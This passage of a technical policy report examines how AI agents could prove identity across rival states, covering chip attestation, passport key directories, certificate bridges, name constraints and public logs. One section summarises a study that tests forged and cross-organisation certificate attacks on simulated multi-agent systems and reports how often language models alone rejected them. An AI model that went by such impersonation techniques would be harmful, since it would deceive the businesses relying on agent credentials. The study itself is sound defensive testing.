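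Makers can also withdraw attestation. NVIDIA runs the services that check its GPUs' reports, supply reference values and report whether a certificate is still valid. A customer can run the checking software itself, but according to Intel's documentation, the local verifier still gets the reference values and certificate status from NVIDIA. NVIDIA's list of claims allows for certificates that are revoked or on temporary hold. If NVIDIA revoked a GPU's certificate, the GPU would probably keep working, but its owner could no longer use attestation to prove anything about it to a stranger.

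In April 2025 Intel closed an older attestation service for commercial reasons, and processors that depended on it could no longer prove to outsiders what software they were running. The online checks could also show NVIDIA which port is checking which GPU.

The US government has considerable influence over these companies. It limits which AI chips they may sell to China, and Intel and AMD stopped shipments to Russia in March 2022. These measures concern sales, and no public order has required a maker to forge or withdraw attestation. But a government that can forbid the sale of a chip could presumably also forbid the services that go with it. The shipping company could therefore lose its proof of provenance because of US sanctions, even if neither it nor the port is American.

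In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain possible "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. NVIDIA denied that its chips have backdoors. A Chinese verifier that shares the regulator's suspicion would be unlikely to accept NVIDIA's root as sufficient proof of what a foreign agent runs.

Chinese companies have alternatives, including the Trusted Cryptography Module, a counterpart to the TPM that China developed and that uses its national algorithms. Hygon licensed processor designs from AMD in 2016 and now sells processors with their own confidential mode, whose certificates end at a Hygon root. The United States put Hygon on a trade blacklist in 2019. Chinese law requires testing and certification for cryptographic products that affect national security or the public interest, and officials can use that requirement to shape what the chips do.

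To accept Hygon's reports, the port would need software that can verify SM2 signatures and would have to trust a company that answers to the Chinese government. Washington and Beijing could each reasonably distrust the other's chips for the same reason. There are also far fewer chipmakers to choose from than there are CAs on the web. A new CA needs some secure hardware and an audit, while a new maker of advanced AI processors needs billions of dollars and access to one of a handful of factories.

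Birkholz and colleagues mention a smaller-scale option in which an organisation vouches only for devices it owns. The port could lend the shipping company a sealed computer that holds the port's key, and accept reports only from that computer. This might suit two companies that trade every week, but it wouldn't help an agent that contacts a thousand strangers in a month.

### When a true answer leads to refusal

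Even if all of this works and the port learns exactly which model the agent runs, the port may turn the agent away because of that model.

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how this can happen even inside one country. Anthropic sought assurances that the government would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one on 25 September 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

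The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In August, however, a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the majority's ruling still stood in mid-November.

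A military contractor might therefore refuse a request from an agent running Claude even if nobody suspects the agent of lying about its model, and better evidence of which model it runs would only make the refusal more certain. The argument that the majority accepted would also apply to almost any developer that can update its model, and a Chinese official could use it against every American one. Attestation partly answers this argument. If the operator runs a fixed copy on its own hardware, a matching hash shows that the developer hasn't changed the model since. Attestation doesn't help when the developer hosts the model, which is how most customers use Claude.

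The other American example concerns how developers trained their models. On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese AI companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, is common and not in itself illegal, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) reported that, in talks in July, Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique.

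A cautious American bank could easily treat the six names as a blocklist, even though an advisory isn't a ban. That would affect many companies outside China, because several of the six publish models that anyone can download and run. A shipping company in Brazil might lose American customers by disclosing that it uses Alibaba's Qwen model, even if it has never dealt with the Chinese government.

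A company could quite easily hide that its model is based on Qwen. If it fine-tunes Qwen, renames the result and signs it, the signature will be valid and the chip will correctly report that the agent runs the signed file, but the new hash will have no visible connection to the original. A hash also cannot show whether a developer used distillation. Only the training records could show that, and the accused company keeps them.

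Honest answers can also get an operator in trouble with its suppliers. Anthropic has barred companies under Chinese majority ownership from its models since September 2025, so such a company would be admitting to a breach of those terms if its agent truthfully reported that it runs Claude. A report from an NVIDIA chip that the company wasn't allowed to buy would cause the same kind of problem, especially since each report can contain a number unique to that GPU.

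The port might do better to require attestation of only a guardrail, a program that filters what an agent takes in or sends out. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) proposes this approach. The guardrail's code is public, and the chip measures it at the start, before the developer loads the agent. The signed report covers the guardrail, the input and the response. The port can check that a filter it approves of ran on this message without asking which country the model came from, though the filter may miss things and the report still depends on a chip maker's root. This wouldn't be enough where the law requires the port to refuse certain models, because the port would have to ask which model the agent runs, and operators of the prohibited models have the strongest reason to lie.

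## How rival states could recognise each other's issuers

States that distrust each other's chips and AI models still read each other's electronic passports. The United States, China, Russia, Ukraine and Iran all belong to the same directory for exchanging the keys needed to check those passports. The directory is probably the best existing model for recognising foreign agent issuers, since it was built for governments that don't trust one another.

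### How a border officer checks a foreign passport

Every state that issues electronic passports runs a country signing authority, whose public key is the trust anchor for that state's passports. The authority certifies document signers, which sign the data on each passport's chip. The standard comes from the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency known as ICAO. As ICAO explains it, a check goes like this:

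1. The reader takes the holder's details, photograph and the accompanying signature from the chip.
2. It verifies the signature with the document signer's certificate.
3. It verifies that certificate with the country signing key of the state that issued the passport.
4. It makes sure that none of these certificates is on a current revocation list.
5. An officer or a camera compares the photograph with the traveller's face.

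Step 3 requires an authentic copy of the foreign state's key. Diplomats can carry it by hand, or a government can email the certificate and send its printed fingerprint by diplomatic mail for the recipient to compare. Doing this with every other state is tedious, so in 2007 ICAO started the Public Key Directory. A new participant deposits its country signing certificate at a ceremony, and the directory uses that certificate to check the participant's later uploads.

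Participants can also publish master lists. In the process ICAO describes, a state collects signing certificates from other states, authenticates them and signs the resulting list. A third state that trusts the state that compiled the list can then use it instead of exchanging certificates with each state separately. ICAO's own master list held 597 certificates on 24 September 2026, several per participant, because states replace their signing keys while older passports remain valid. ICAO leaves each user of the list to decide which certificates to trust.

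### Why the passport system survives distrust

Each state vouches only for its own passports. Iran's key can't produce a valid American passport, because the passport reader checks American passports against the American key. A border service can therefore load a hostile state's key without putting its own citizens' identities at risk. On the web, by contrast, accepting one more certificate authority usually exposes every site to forged certificates.

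Accepting another state's passport-signing key also commits a government to very little. The signature shows that the state issued the passport, but a border officer can still ask for a visa, check a watch list or refuse entry. By contrast, critics of the EU's Article 45 feared that recognising an issuer would force browsers to rely on it.

A state can still lie about its own people. Britain accused two Russian military intelligence officers of the 2018 nerve agent attack in Salisbury, and said they had travelled on genuine Russian passports in false names. A signature check can't catch this, because the real issuer signed the false information, but it does stop ordinary forgers. Several EU countries, including Denmark and the Czech Republic, now refuse Russian passports without a chip but still accept those with one.

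The directory had 110 participants in June 2026, according to ICAO (2026). They include non-states such as the European Union and the United Nations, and many of ICAO's 193 member states do not take part. China and the United States both sit on ICAO's 15-member board for the directory. According to Bundesdruckerei's *Ten years of safe travel worldwide* (2026), the company, which is Germany's state-owned security printer, ran the system for ten years before handing it to another company, Netrust, in 2026. Russia and Iran had joined before Bundesdruckerei took over, and ICAO's membership list still included both in late 2025.

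The directory's data is patchier than its membership suggests. Joining is voluntary and costs money, and participants don't have to publish master lists or keep them up to date. ICAO updates its own list only about every three months, and some certificates in the directory don't meet the technical standard. In September 2026 ICAO was still urging participants to "redouble their efforts" to make full use of the system. The Secure Identity Alliance's *Understanding Public Key Infrastructure (PKI) in Passport Management* adds that some certificates reach border services by other routes.

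A quarterly list might be good enough for the national keys behind agent credentials, which would change rarely, but it would be far too slow for reporting a stolen key. Unlike a passport officer, the port has no face to compare and no person to detain, so it needs revocation data within minutes or credentials that expire within hours.

### Routing, domain names and the EU's lists

Internet routing uses five trust anchors, run by regional registries based in the United States, the Netherlands, Australia, Uruguay and Mauritius. The registries certify who holds which blocks of internet addresses. Networks announce which blocks they can deliver traffic to, and a false announcement can divert somebody else's traffic. To guard against this, the holder of a block can sign a statement naming the network that may announce it.

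Political rivals can fall within the same registry's region. The Dutch registry serves both Russia and Ukraine, and the Australian one serves both China and Taiwan. Each certificate lists the addresses it covers, and its holder can't certify any others. But the root certificates of all five registries now cover every address, so only a registry's own restraint stops it from certifying addresses in another's region.

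Most networks that check routing signatures still accept an announcement nobody has signed for, so a company that loses its certificate usually loses protection but stays online. An agent without a credential, by contrast, would be turned away. Depending on one regional body is risky even without hostile governments. Lawsuits, for example, left the African registry, in Mauritius, without a functioning board for about three years.

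Signed domain names start from a single root, which signs the keys of .cn, .nl and the other participating top-level domains. Each domain's operator can sign only for the names beneath it. The root's operator could in theory replace the key for .cn, but everyone would be able to see the change.

Rival states accept this root largely because they built their networks on it decades ago, and leaving would now be expensive. A new root for agents wouldn't have that advantage, because China and the United States would have to agree on its operator before either depended on it.

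The European Commission publishes a signed list that links to each EU member state's list of trusted issuers. To check an issuer, software starts from the Commission's certificates, which appear in the EU's Official Journal, and follows the links to the national list and then the issuer. An issuer that Hungary approves has the same legal standing in Portugal and can certify Portuguese companies.

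EU members can recognise each other's issuers because they share laws, supervisory rules and a court. EU law treats issuers from non-EU countries as equivalent only under an agreement or a formal Commission decision. Two rival blocs could copy the EU's file format, but they have no common court to settle a complaint about a dishonest issuer.

### Bridges between certificate systems

Suppose the Dutch and Chinese governments each run a root for company credentials. The Dutch root could cross-sign the Chinese one, so that Dutch software accepts Chinese credentials without a new trust anchor. This scales badly because connecting every pair of *n* national systems takes n(n − 1)/2 agreements, or 5,995 for 110 systems.

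A bridge authority reduces the number to 110. Each national root exchanges signatures with the bridge. The Dutch buyer's software follows a chain from the Dutch root to the bridge, the Chinese root, the Chinese issuer and finally the supplier. The buyer doesn't add the bridge to its list of trust anchors. The US government uses a bridge to connect the certificate systems of its agencies and some outside organisations.

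Certificates along the chain can also map one country's assurance levels to another's. The Dutch root might accept China's highest level of company check as equal to its own middle level. But somebody has to compare the two sets of rules first. OpenID Foundation's *OIDF presents at ITU-T workshop on digital ID and agentic AI* (2026) describes such a comparison by a group called SIDI Hub, covering more than ten countries. It names the United States, Japan and Singapore among them, but not China or Russia.

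A bridge is risky because it passes trust along. If it admits a new country, every connected system may automatically begin to accept that country's issuers, including systems whose governments would have refused. A member can put limits in the certificate it gives the bridge, but the member has to foresee what it will want to exclude. The bridge's operator could also connect a false national root, and every member would need to notice and cut the link.

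OpenID Federation, a newer standard for linking organisations through signed statements, is more flexible because it lets an issuer belong to several federations at once. A Shenzhen issuer could have one chain to a Chinese anchor and another to a neutral one, though the buyer would still have to choose which anchors to accept. The OpenID Foundation reports that the Italian government and eduGAIN, a network for university logins, have chosen the standard.

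A directory like ICAO's scales as a bridge does, because each state uploads its key only once. But the directory distributes keys without cross-certifying the states' systems, so it seems a better fit for governments that would find it embarrassing to certify a rival.

### What the limits on France's authority show

Name constraints are the web's closest equivalent to the passport rule. Google imposed one on the French agency ANSSI in December 2013, after the French Treasury used one of ANSSI's intermediate certificates to inspect traffic on a private network with the users' knowledge.

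Chrome then began to reject ANSSI's certificates unless the domain name ended in .fr or one of twelve codes for French overseas territories, such as .re for Réunion. Google put the limit in Chrome's own code, so it didn't need France to agree or to issue new certificates. The port could limit a Chinese issuer the same way, without Beijing's cooperation.

The limit was rough because domain endings don't match nationality. ANSSI could no longer certify a French company's .com site, but it could still certify a foreign company's site under .fr. ANSSI could also have helped to intercept traffic to French sites, so the limit protected users of other domains but left users of French domains as exposed as before.

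Name constraints can also fail if they cover the wrong type of name. A certificate may contain several types, such as a domain, an email address and a company's details. Under the usual certificate standard, a limit on one type has no effect on a certificate that contains no name of that type. If the port restricted a Chinese issuer to domains under .cn, the issuer could leave out the domain and identify an agent by a Dutch company's registration number. The port has to limit the type of identifier it uses and reject credentials that lack it.

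European certificates already have a suitable format for company numbers. The code NTRNL, for example, means the number after it comes from the Dutch trade register. Software only has to compare the last two letters of the code with the issuer's country.

### A supplier in Shenzhen and a buyer in Rotterdam

Suppose a buyer in Rotterdam wants 5,000 electric motors from a supplier in Shenzhen. The supplier's agent sends a quote and asks for a €100,000 deposit. The buyer's agent needs to confirm that it is dealing with the real supplier, and the supplier's agent needs to confirm the buyer's identity before it reserves factory time.

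Both companies have official numbers. The buyer has an eight-digit number from the Dutch Chamber of Commerce. *Digital Identity Development in China* (You, 2026), a set of slides for a March workshop in Geneva, explains that every Chinese legal entity has an 18-character code that includes the district of the office that registered it. Its author works at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, which is testing an identity network for agents. According to the slides, there is no mutual recognition between the two sides' systems for vouching for such numbers.

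Imagine that four Dutch issuers and six Chinese ones certify companies for this purpose. The arrangements below differ in which of them could pass off an impostor:

| Arrangement | As the supplier, to the buyer | As the buyer, to the supplier | As a Dutch bank, to the buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate lists | 4 Dutch issuers | 6 Chinese issuers | 4 Dutch issuers |
| Full cross-recognition | All 10 | All 10 | All 10 |
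| Each side's own companies only | 6 Chinese issuers | 4 Dutch issuers | 4 Dutch issuers |

**Separate lists.** The buyer accepts only Dutch issuers and the supplier only Chinese ones, so at first the agents can't identify each other. Each company then has to get a second credential from an issuer the other accepts. A Dutch issuer has no special knowledge of Shenzhen companies and may have to rely on scanned documents, so a fraudster posing as the supplier could fool even an honest issuer. A dishonest Dutch issuer could knowingly certify the fraudster and share the deposit. The real supplier might not find out until an angry buyer called. A Dutch issuer could also refuse the supplier a credential and keep it out of the Dutch market. A dishonest Chinese issuer could do the same to the Rotterdam company in China, but it couldn't deceive the buyer.

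Under full cross-recognition, the two governments agree to accept all of each other's issuers for any company. Each agent then needs only its home credential, and the deal goes ahead. But a dishonest Chinese issuer can certify an impostor as the buyer's own bank, and the buyer's agent will accept it. Dutch companies that have never traded with China face the same risk, and a dishonest Dutch issuer could certify impostors as Chinese companies, which agents in China would accept.

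Even if all the issuers are honest, having more of them raises the chance that one is hacked. If each issuer able to impersonate the bank has an independent 1% chance of a serious breach in a year, the chance of at least one breach is about 3.9% (1 − 0.99⁴) with the four Dutch issuers and about 9.6% (1 − 0.99¹⁰) with all ten.

**Each side accepts the other's issuers only for the other side's own companies.** The buyer accepts Chinese issuers only for companies with a Chinese registration number, and the supplier applies the same rule to Dutch issuers. Each company still needs only one credential for the deal to go ahead. The restriction stops a dishonest issuer in either country from posing as a company in the other, such as the Dutch bank or the Shenzhen supplier.

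The remaining dangers to the buyer come from China's issuers lying about Chinese companies. An issuer could invent a supplier, or give a security service a credential in the real supplier's name so that it could read the buyer's orders. It could also revoke the real supplier's credential mid-deal. The buyer already depends on the Chinese state for the company register, so it gives up less by trusting these issuers than it might seem. A Chinese issuer that helped steal deposits would also hurt China's exporters, though this wouldn't deter spying on one carefully chosen buyer.

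The buyer can reduce the risk by saving the supplier's key after a successful order and treating any new key with suspicion. It could also ask for a second signature from an issuer outside China. Large deposits can go through a bank that holds the money until the motors arrive, as many already do.

The Chinese credential should count only as evidence that a particular company controls a particular key, and the buyer can still refuse to trade with that company. Recognising the credential then involves about as little commitment as reading a passport.

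Company structures will complicate the rule, because a Shenzhen manufacturer may invoice through a Hong Kong company, which is in a different register. The passport system has a similar problem, since mainland China, Hong Kong and Macao all use the country code CN. Border services tell the three sets of certificates apart by the name of the issuing organisation. The buyer's list would need a separate entry for each register, not just each country.

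### Testing the rule on simulated organisations

The November 2026 study *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* tests much the same rule between organisations. It simulates eight organisations, each with its own CA and five agents. The organisations have no shared root and exchange their CAs' public keys in advance. Each CA may certify only its own organisation's agents.

Nguyen and Husain, of California State Polytechnic University, Pomona, tried 14 kinds of attack. They ran most attacks 75 times, using five language models, five wordings and three repetitions, and added one layer of defence at a time. Five separate language model runs voted on whether each attack had failed. Four of these used models that were also being tested, so some models graded their own behaviour.

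In the forged-certificate attack, an outsider presents a certificate from a certificate authority that the group doesn't recognise. When the system checked only that the request carried a valid signature, it stopped 56% of attempts. The attacker's key was real, so the requests passed the signature check, and the attempts that failed did so because the language models rejected them as suspicious. Once the system also checked who had issued the certificate, it stopped every attempt.

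In another attack, closer to the Rotterdam case, a recognised CA vouches for an organisation that isn't its own, as a dishonest Chinese issuer might for a Dutch bank. The models alone stopped 75% of these attempts, and the rule limiting each CA to its own organisation stopped all of them.

The 100% figures aren't surprising, because ordinary code either finds the right issuer or refuses the request. The 56% and 75% figures are more informative because they show that a port shouldn't leave the decision to its agent's judgement, even though some models are quite good at spotting a suspicious request. The checks were also fast, at about 174 microseconds for a whole request.

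The attack tests used only two of the eight organisations, and everything ran as one program on one computer. The system checked certificates, like models, only where a request first entered the group. At later handovers between organisations, the only entry check was whether the partner had been revoked. The study therefore tests the rule's logic more than its use across a real border.

The simulation also assumes that the members already agree whom to trust, so nobody has to decide whether to admit a hostile government's CA or argue about which organisation owns a name. The rule leaves the same gap as in Shenzhen, since a compromised CA can still issue false credentials for its own organisation. Removing that CA requires every member to learn of the revocation, and the study didn't measure how long that would take.

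### Who could run a directory?

ICAO has experience running the passport directory, and rival states already take part in it. But its remit is civil aviation, and it has no role in identifying companies. Governments do most passport checks, whereas most of the parties checking agents would be businesses, and ICAO is still only exploring paid access to the directory for private companies. Copying ICAO's methods would be easier than persuading its members to take on company credentials.

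On 9 July 2026 the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for digital technology, launched a focus group on trust and identity for humans and AI agents (ITU, 2026). It is open to outside experts and is supposed to produce common definitions, reference designs and a plan for future standards. The group scheduled its first meeting for Paris in November and its second for Geneva in January 2027.

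The ITU group's leaders come from more than one bloc. In June, the ITU named Debora Comparin of the French company Thales as chair and Liangliang Zhang of the Chinese company Huawei as vice-chair (ITU, 2026). Amir Banifatemi had joined Comparin as co-chair by the launch. The ITU also publishes the X.509 certificate format, and the group may study how to adapt it for agents.

Its terms of reference are narrow, though, and exclude AI governance, agent protocols and the content of digital IDs, which ITU treats as a national matter. ITU also accepts that no single authority can establish or enforce trust across borders, and suggests reviewing ICAO's system as a model. The parent body already has 25 projects related to AI agents, according to ITU-T Study Group 17's *LS update of SG17 on Agentic AI* (2026). These may produce a common format long before anyone agrees on a list of issuers. The ITU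 sets standards but can't enforce them (The Next Web, 2026).

The ITU could fairly soon help with one modest task, keeping issuers' identification numbers unique. Together with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), it maintains a worldwide numbering tree in which each country has its own branch, such as 156 for China and 528 for the Netherlands. In June it set up new registration authorities under this tree for Burkina Faso and Côte d'Ivoire. If national agent issuers took their numbers from this tree, two hostile states couldn't accidentally use the same number, as they could under the Beijing university design.

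The legal-entity identifier system suits the Rotterdam case better, because it already identifies companies. Financial regulators created it after the 2008 crisis, during which they had struggled to work out which firms owed money to whom. Each company gets a 20-character code linked to a public record of its name, address and registration. The Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation (GLEIF), a non-profit in Switzerland, approves the organisations that issue the codes. A committee of public authorities, including American and Chinese ones, oversees GLEIF.

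GLEIF has also created a signed version of the codes, called the vLEI. GLEIF uses its root key to authorise issuers, which give credentials to companies, and a company can then give credentials to people who act for it. The same chain could extend to AI agents. You reports that both the codes and the signed version are growing quickly in China.

But GLEIF would be a single root for both blocs, and a Swiss court or sanctions order could affect all of its users. Many of its issuers serve companies in several countries, so a buyer that wanted each side's issuers to cover only that side's companies would have to add that rule itself. Only around three million of the many millions of trading companies have a code, which they must pay to renew every year, and a small Shenzhen workshop probably doesn't have one. GLEIF's codes could still be useful as shared identifiers for larger companies, even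 if national issuers signed the credentials.

Bilateral lists need the least agreement. China and the EU could each publish the keys of the issuers they approve for their own companies, exchange the keys' fingerprints through diplomats and let businesses choose whether to use the lists. Either side could withdraw without affecting other countries' arrangements. China already has narrower projects of this kind with Singapore, on electronic shipping documents, and with Malaysia, on certificates of origin and driving licences (You). The domain trust lists in the Beijing university's draft could hold such bilateral entries if China's national system adopts those lists.

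Recognition is therefore most likely to start between pairs of states, and a neutral directory could come later to save them from repeating the exchange with every partner. States would accept the directory more readily if it only delivered keys, as ICAO's does. Taiwan, for example, issues passports with chips but is missing from ICAO's list of participants, and China would probably object to a separate Taiwanese entry in a directory for agents too. Other governments can still get Taiwan's passport keys directly and check its travellers. But if companies could trade only through issuers in a central directory, leaving Taiwan out would also shut out its exporters.

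## Public logs and multiple signatures as checks on issuers

Even after two governments agree on which issuers to accept, one of those issuers can certify an impostor. A public log of everything issuers sign lets victims find the false credential afterwards. A relying party can also require signatures from several issuers that are unlikely to collude. The web has long relied on logs, but rules requiring several signatures are much rarer.

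### How a public log works

The web's logging system is called Certificate Transparency. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, describe the newest design. Browsers still use the previous version, which works in much the same way:

1. Before issuing a certificate, the CA sends a draft with the same contents to several logs. A log accepts only certificates that chain up to a root on its own list, which keeps out junk.
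2. Each log returns a signed timestamp, a promise to add the certificate within a set time, typically 24 hours. The CA puts these timestamps in the finished certificate.
3. The browser checks the timestamps. Google's *Chrome Certificate Transparency Policy* requires two for certificates that last up to 180 days and three for longer ones, from at least two log operators.
4. The log adds the certificate to a Merkle tree, which reduces the whole list to a single hash called the root hash, and signs that hash.
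5. Anyone can ask the log to prove that a certificate is in the list, or that today's list still contains everything in yesterday's.
6. Monitors download the entries and search them for names they care about.

In a log with seven entries, for example, the operator hashes each entry to get H₁ to H₇, then hashes neighbouring pairs together, so that H₁₂ is the hash of H₁ and H₂. H₁₂ and H₃₄ combine into H₁₂₃₄, and H₅₆ and the leftover H₇ combine into H₅₆₇. Those two combine into the root hash, which changes if any entry changes.

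To prove that entry 4 is in the log, the operator supplies three hashes, H₃, H₁₂ and H₅₆₇, which together are called a proof of inclusion. The checker hashes entry 4, combines the result with each of the three in turn, and compares the outcome with the signed root hash. For a log with two billion entries, the proof contains only about 31 hashes, or roughly a kilobyte.

A proof of consistency shows that nobody has rewritten the log. For example, a monitor saved the root hash, H₁₂₃₄, when the log had four entries. The operator now supplies H₅₆₇, and the monitor combines the two hashes. If the result is the new root hash, the first four entries haven't changed.

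None of this shows that a certificate is genuine, because a log accepts false certificates as well as real ones, and only the owner of the name can reliably tell them apart.

### Symantec and Fina

In September 2015 Google found in the logs a certificate for google.com that it had never ordered. Symantec's staff had created it during a test, and it was valid for one day. In January 2017 Andrew Ayer, who runs a monitoring service, found about a hundred more improper Symantec certificates in the logs, and the investigation that followed led browsers to stop trusting the company. *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants* (Treitz, 2026) cites the Symantec case as a success for the logging system.

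The logs also recorded certificates that Fina, a Croatian CA, should not have issued, but nobody acted on the entries for a long time. Between February 2024 and August 2025, Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1, the address of Cloudflare's public service for looking up domain names. Someone who impersonated that service could see which sites people were visiting and send them to fake ones. Fina said it had entered the wrong address while testing its systems. It revoked some of the certificates within minutes, but one from May 2025 stayed valid for more than three months.

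A post on a technology forum reported the unauthorized certificates on 1 September 2025. Cloudflare's staff misjudged two reports sent to the company over the next two days, and began to investigate only after a message appeared on a public mailing list. In *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), Cloudflare admits to three failures. Its monitoring system didn't send alerts about certificates for IP addresses, the company hadn't filtered alerts well enough for staff to keep up with them, and it had therefore left alerts off for some of its own domains.

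Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had misused the certificates. Chrome, Firefox and Apple's devices didn't trust Fina by default, but Windows did. Microsoft blocked the certificates about nine hours after Cloudflare notified it.

Cloudflare operates a log and offers customers a monitoring service, but it still missed twelve false certificates for 1.1.1.1, one of its best-known addresses. A shipping company with two IT staff would probably miss a false certificate too. Cloudflare also calls the discovery lucky, because most software that uses 1.1.1.1 doesn't require certificates to be logged, so Fina could have issued working ones without logging them. The non-browser software in the eMudhra case was exposed for the same reason.

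Even a perfect monitor may be too late to stop an agent that uses a false credential. If the credential enters the log at 9:00 and the port releases a container to the impostor at 9:05, the real company can only complain afterward. A log mainly deters issuers that have something to lose. It also gives the victim a signed record that the issuer can't easily disown, although a government-run issuer could claim that its key was stolen.

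### Who runs the logs, and under which law?

Treitz counts seven log operators trusted by Chrome and Firefox, and eight trusted by Safari. Google, Cloudflare, DigiCert, Sectigo and Let's Encrypt are based in the United States and subject to its courts. TrustAsia is subject to Chinese law, and *Call for 2027 Log Shards* (2025) notes that TrustAsia's 2026 logs are on both Google's and Apple's lists. IPng, a small Swiss network company, describes its logs in *Certificate Transparency*. Geomys, Filippo Valsorda's open-source firm, also runs a log.

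In practice, American log operators dominate. Valsorda (2026), in *Embedded SCT distribution dashboard*, found that most large CAs mainly use logs run by Google, DigiCert and Sectigo. Let's Encrypt was the only large CA that spread its certificates evenly.

This concentration matters because an attacker needs few operators to deceive a browser. *Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (Syta, Tamas and colleagues, 2015) points out that the keys of one CA and two logs are enough, as are signatures that the attacker forces them to make. Chrome's rule about separate operators protects users against one corrupt company, but not against a government that can give orders to several. The United States has at least five accepted operators within its jurisdiction. China has only TrustAsia, so it would need to steal a key or find a willing partner abroad. There is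 no public evidence that any government has deceived browsers this way.

More countries could afford to run a log. Valsorda, in *You Should Run a Certificate Transparency Log*, puts the cost at $10,000 a year or less and calls the list of independent operators "uncomfortably short". But a new log also needs Google's approval, and Google reserves the right in its *Certificate Transparency Log Policy* to remove any log at any time and for any reason. Firefox uses Google's list of approved logs too, according to Mozilla's Ben Wilson in *Updated Mozilla CT Log Policy* (2025).

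Developers of agent software can't just copy Chrome's list of logs. In *log lists*, Google forbids other programs from using it to enforce logging without written permission. Google's *Upcoming changes for applications using Chrome's CT Log Lists* attributes this rule to several apps breaking badly when Google changed the list. Someone would have to maintain a separate list of logs for agents, as well as the list of issuers.

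Rival log systems already exist in Russia and China. Yandex's *Certificate Transparency policy* says that its browser accepts certificates from Russia's national CA if they carry a timestamp from Yandex's own log. ZoTrus' *List of the ZT Browser trusted SM2 certificate transparency log system* names three logs for certificates that use China's national algorithms. A Dutch bank that watches only the logs Google accepts wouldn't see a false certificate in either system.

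Logging rules can also lead browsers to reject honest websites. In early November 2025, Sectigo was the only operator on Apple's list with usable logs for certificates expiring in 2027, although browsers require timestamps from two operators. *cas are issuing broken certificates again* reported in December that, as a result, 16 CAs had issued certificates that some browsers would reject. An operator could cause the same problem deliberately by refusing to log a rival bloc's credentials.

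### One log with two versions

A dishonest operator could keep two versions of the same log. *Gyokuro* (2026) describes an operator that shows a version containing a false certificate to the software it wants to deceive, and a version without that certificate to the monitors. Between blocs, the port could receive proof that a credential is in the log while the shipping company named in the credential sees a log without it. Each side's consistency proofs would succeed because each version only grows.

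The port and the company could expose this by comparing root hashes. Two different root hashes signed by the operator for the same number of entries prove that it cheated. But the port and the company would have to exchange the hashes, and companies in hostile blocs may have no regular way to do that.

Independent witnesses could check on clients' behalf that a log shows everyone the same version. A witness is a server that stores the last root hash it signed and signs a new one only after checking a proof that the two are consistent. An honest witness therefore never signs both versions of a split log. *Think Global, Act Local* (2020) shows that witnesses can prevent a split this way without communicating with each other, provided that clients require enough signatures.

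Suppose the port accepts a root hash only if q of N witnesses have signed it, and at most f witnesses are dishonest. Two conflicting root hashes would need 2q signatures in total, so at least 2q − N witnesses would have to sign both. Honest witnesses won't do that, so the operator can't get both hashes accepted if 2q − N is greater than f.

If each of three blocs has three witnesses and one whole bloc may cheat, then N = 9 and f = 3, and the port needs seven signatures. However, any bloc could freeze the log by withholding its three signatures, because only six would remain. Adding a tenth witness from a neutral country fixes this. Any two sets of seven out of ten share at least four witnesses, one more than the dishonest bloc controls, and seven witnesses remain if a bloc withdraws.

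Ten witnesses would be easy to run, since Syta and colleagues collected signatures from about 8,000 in two seconds. Geomys' *The Navigli Staging Witness* describes a test server in an existing witness network, though browsers don't currently require witness signatures. Witnesses should also be politically easier to recruit than issuers, because a witness confirms only that it has seen the log. A Chinese witness could sign a log of American credentials without vouching for any of them.

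Witnesses don't catch a log operator that returns a timestamp for a certificate and then leaves the certificate out of the log it shows to everyone. Treitz used a program that searches for attacks on security protocols and found that comparing root hashes doesn't remove the need to trust the log. Chrome can detect such omissions through an audit in which users who opt in send timestamps to Google, which checks whether the matching certificates appeared in the log. This requires an auditor, and rival blocs would be unlikely to share one run by Google.

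For agents, a simpler solution is to replace the promise with a proof of inclusion. The shipping company could attach this proof and a root hash signed by the witnesses, and the port could check both without contacting anyone. The company would have to wait until the log had added its credential, but Google requires the newest type of log to add entries within a minute. The compact post-quantum certificates that Chrome plans to support work on the same principle.

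### What would a log of agents reveal?

Public logs of web certificates already leak business information. Certera's *Chrome Policy Update 2026* warns that they can permanently expose the names of internal systems and unreleased products. Companies could once avoid this by asking their certificate authority not to log a certificate, but DigiCert ended that option for its public website certificates in June 2026.

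A log of agents could reveal much more. If the shipping company gives each of 40 agents a new credential every hour, the log will show how many agents it runs, when it adds more and when it switches them off. If the credentials list permissions, competitors may learn that the company has started buying fuel in a new country. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) describes a similar problem on public blockchains, where the activity of trading agents can expose an owner's holdings and strategy. Logging private individuals' agents would raise greater concerns, since an entry could reveal that a named person uses a medical or legal service.

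*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) suggests limiting such exposure with zero-knowledge proofs, which the first section described. But if a log hides every name, a company cannot search it for false credentials in its own name.

The number of log entries would also be a problem. A company running forty agents with hourly credentials would produce about 175,000 entries in six months. About 11,000 such companies would produce as many entries as the biggest six-month web log so far, which held 1.93 billion by Valsorda's count.

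Logging only the certificates that identify companies avoids most of these difficulties. A company's existence is usually public already, and a false certificate in its name is the log entry it most needs to find. The company's own system can then sign credentials for individual agents without publishing them. The Agent Name Service instead logs every version of an agent, which gives outsiders a better history but also shows them how often the company changes its software.

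Individuals need a different kind of log. WhatsApp logs its users' encryption keys in disguised form, so that a user's app can check that user's own key but outsiders can't list everyone. An issuer of personal agent credentials could do the same. The user's app would then have to do the monitoring, because journalists and researchers couldn't search the log for victims.

### Requiring more than one signature

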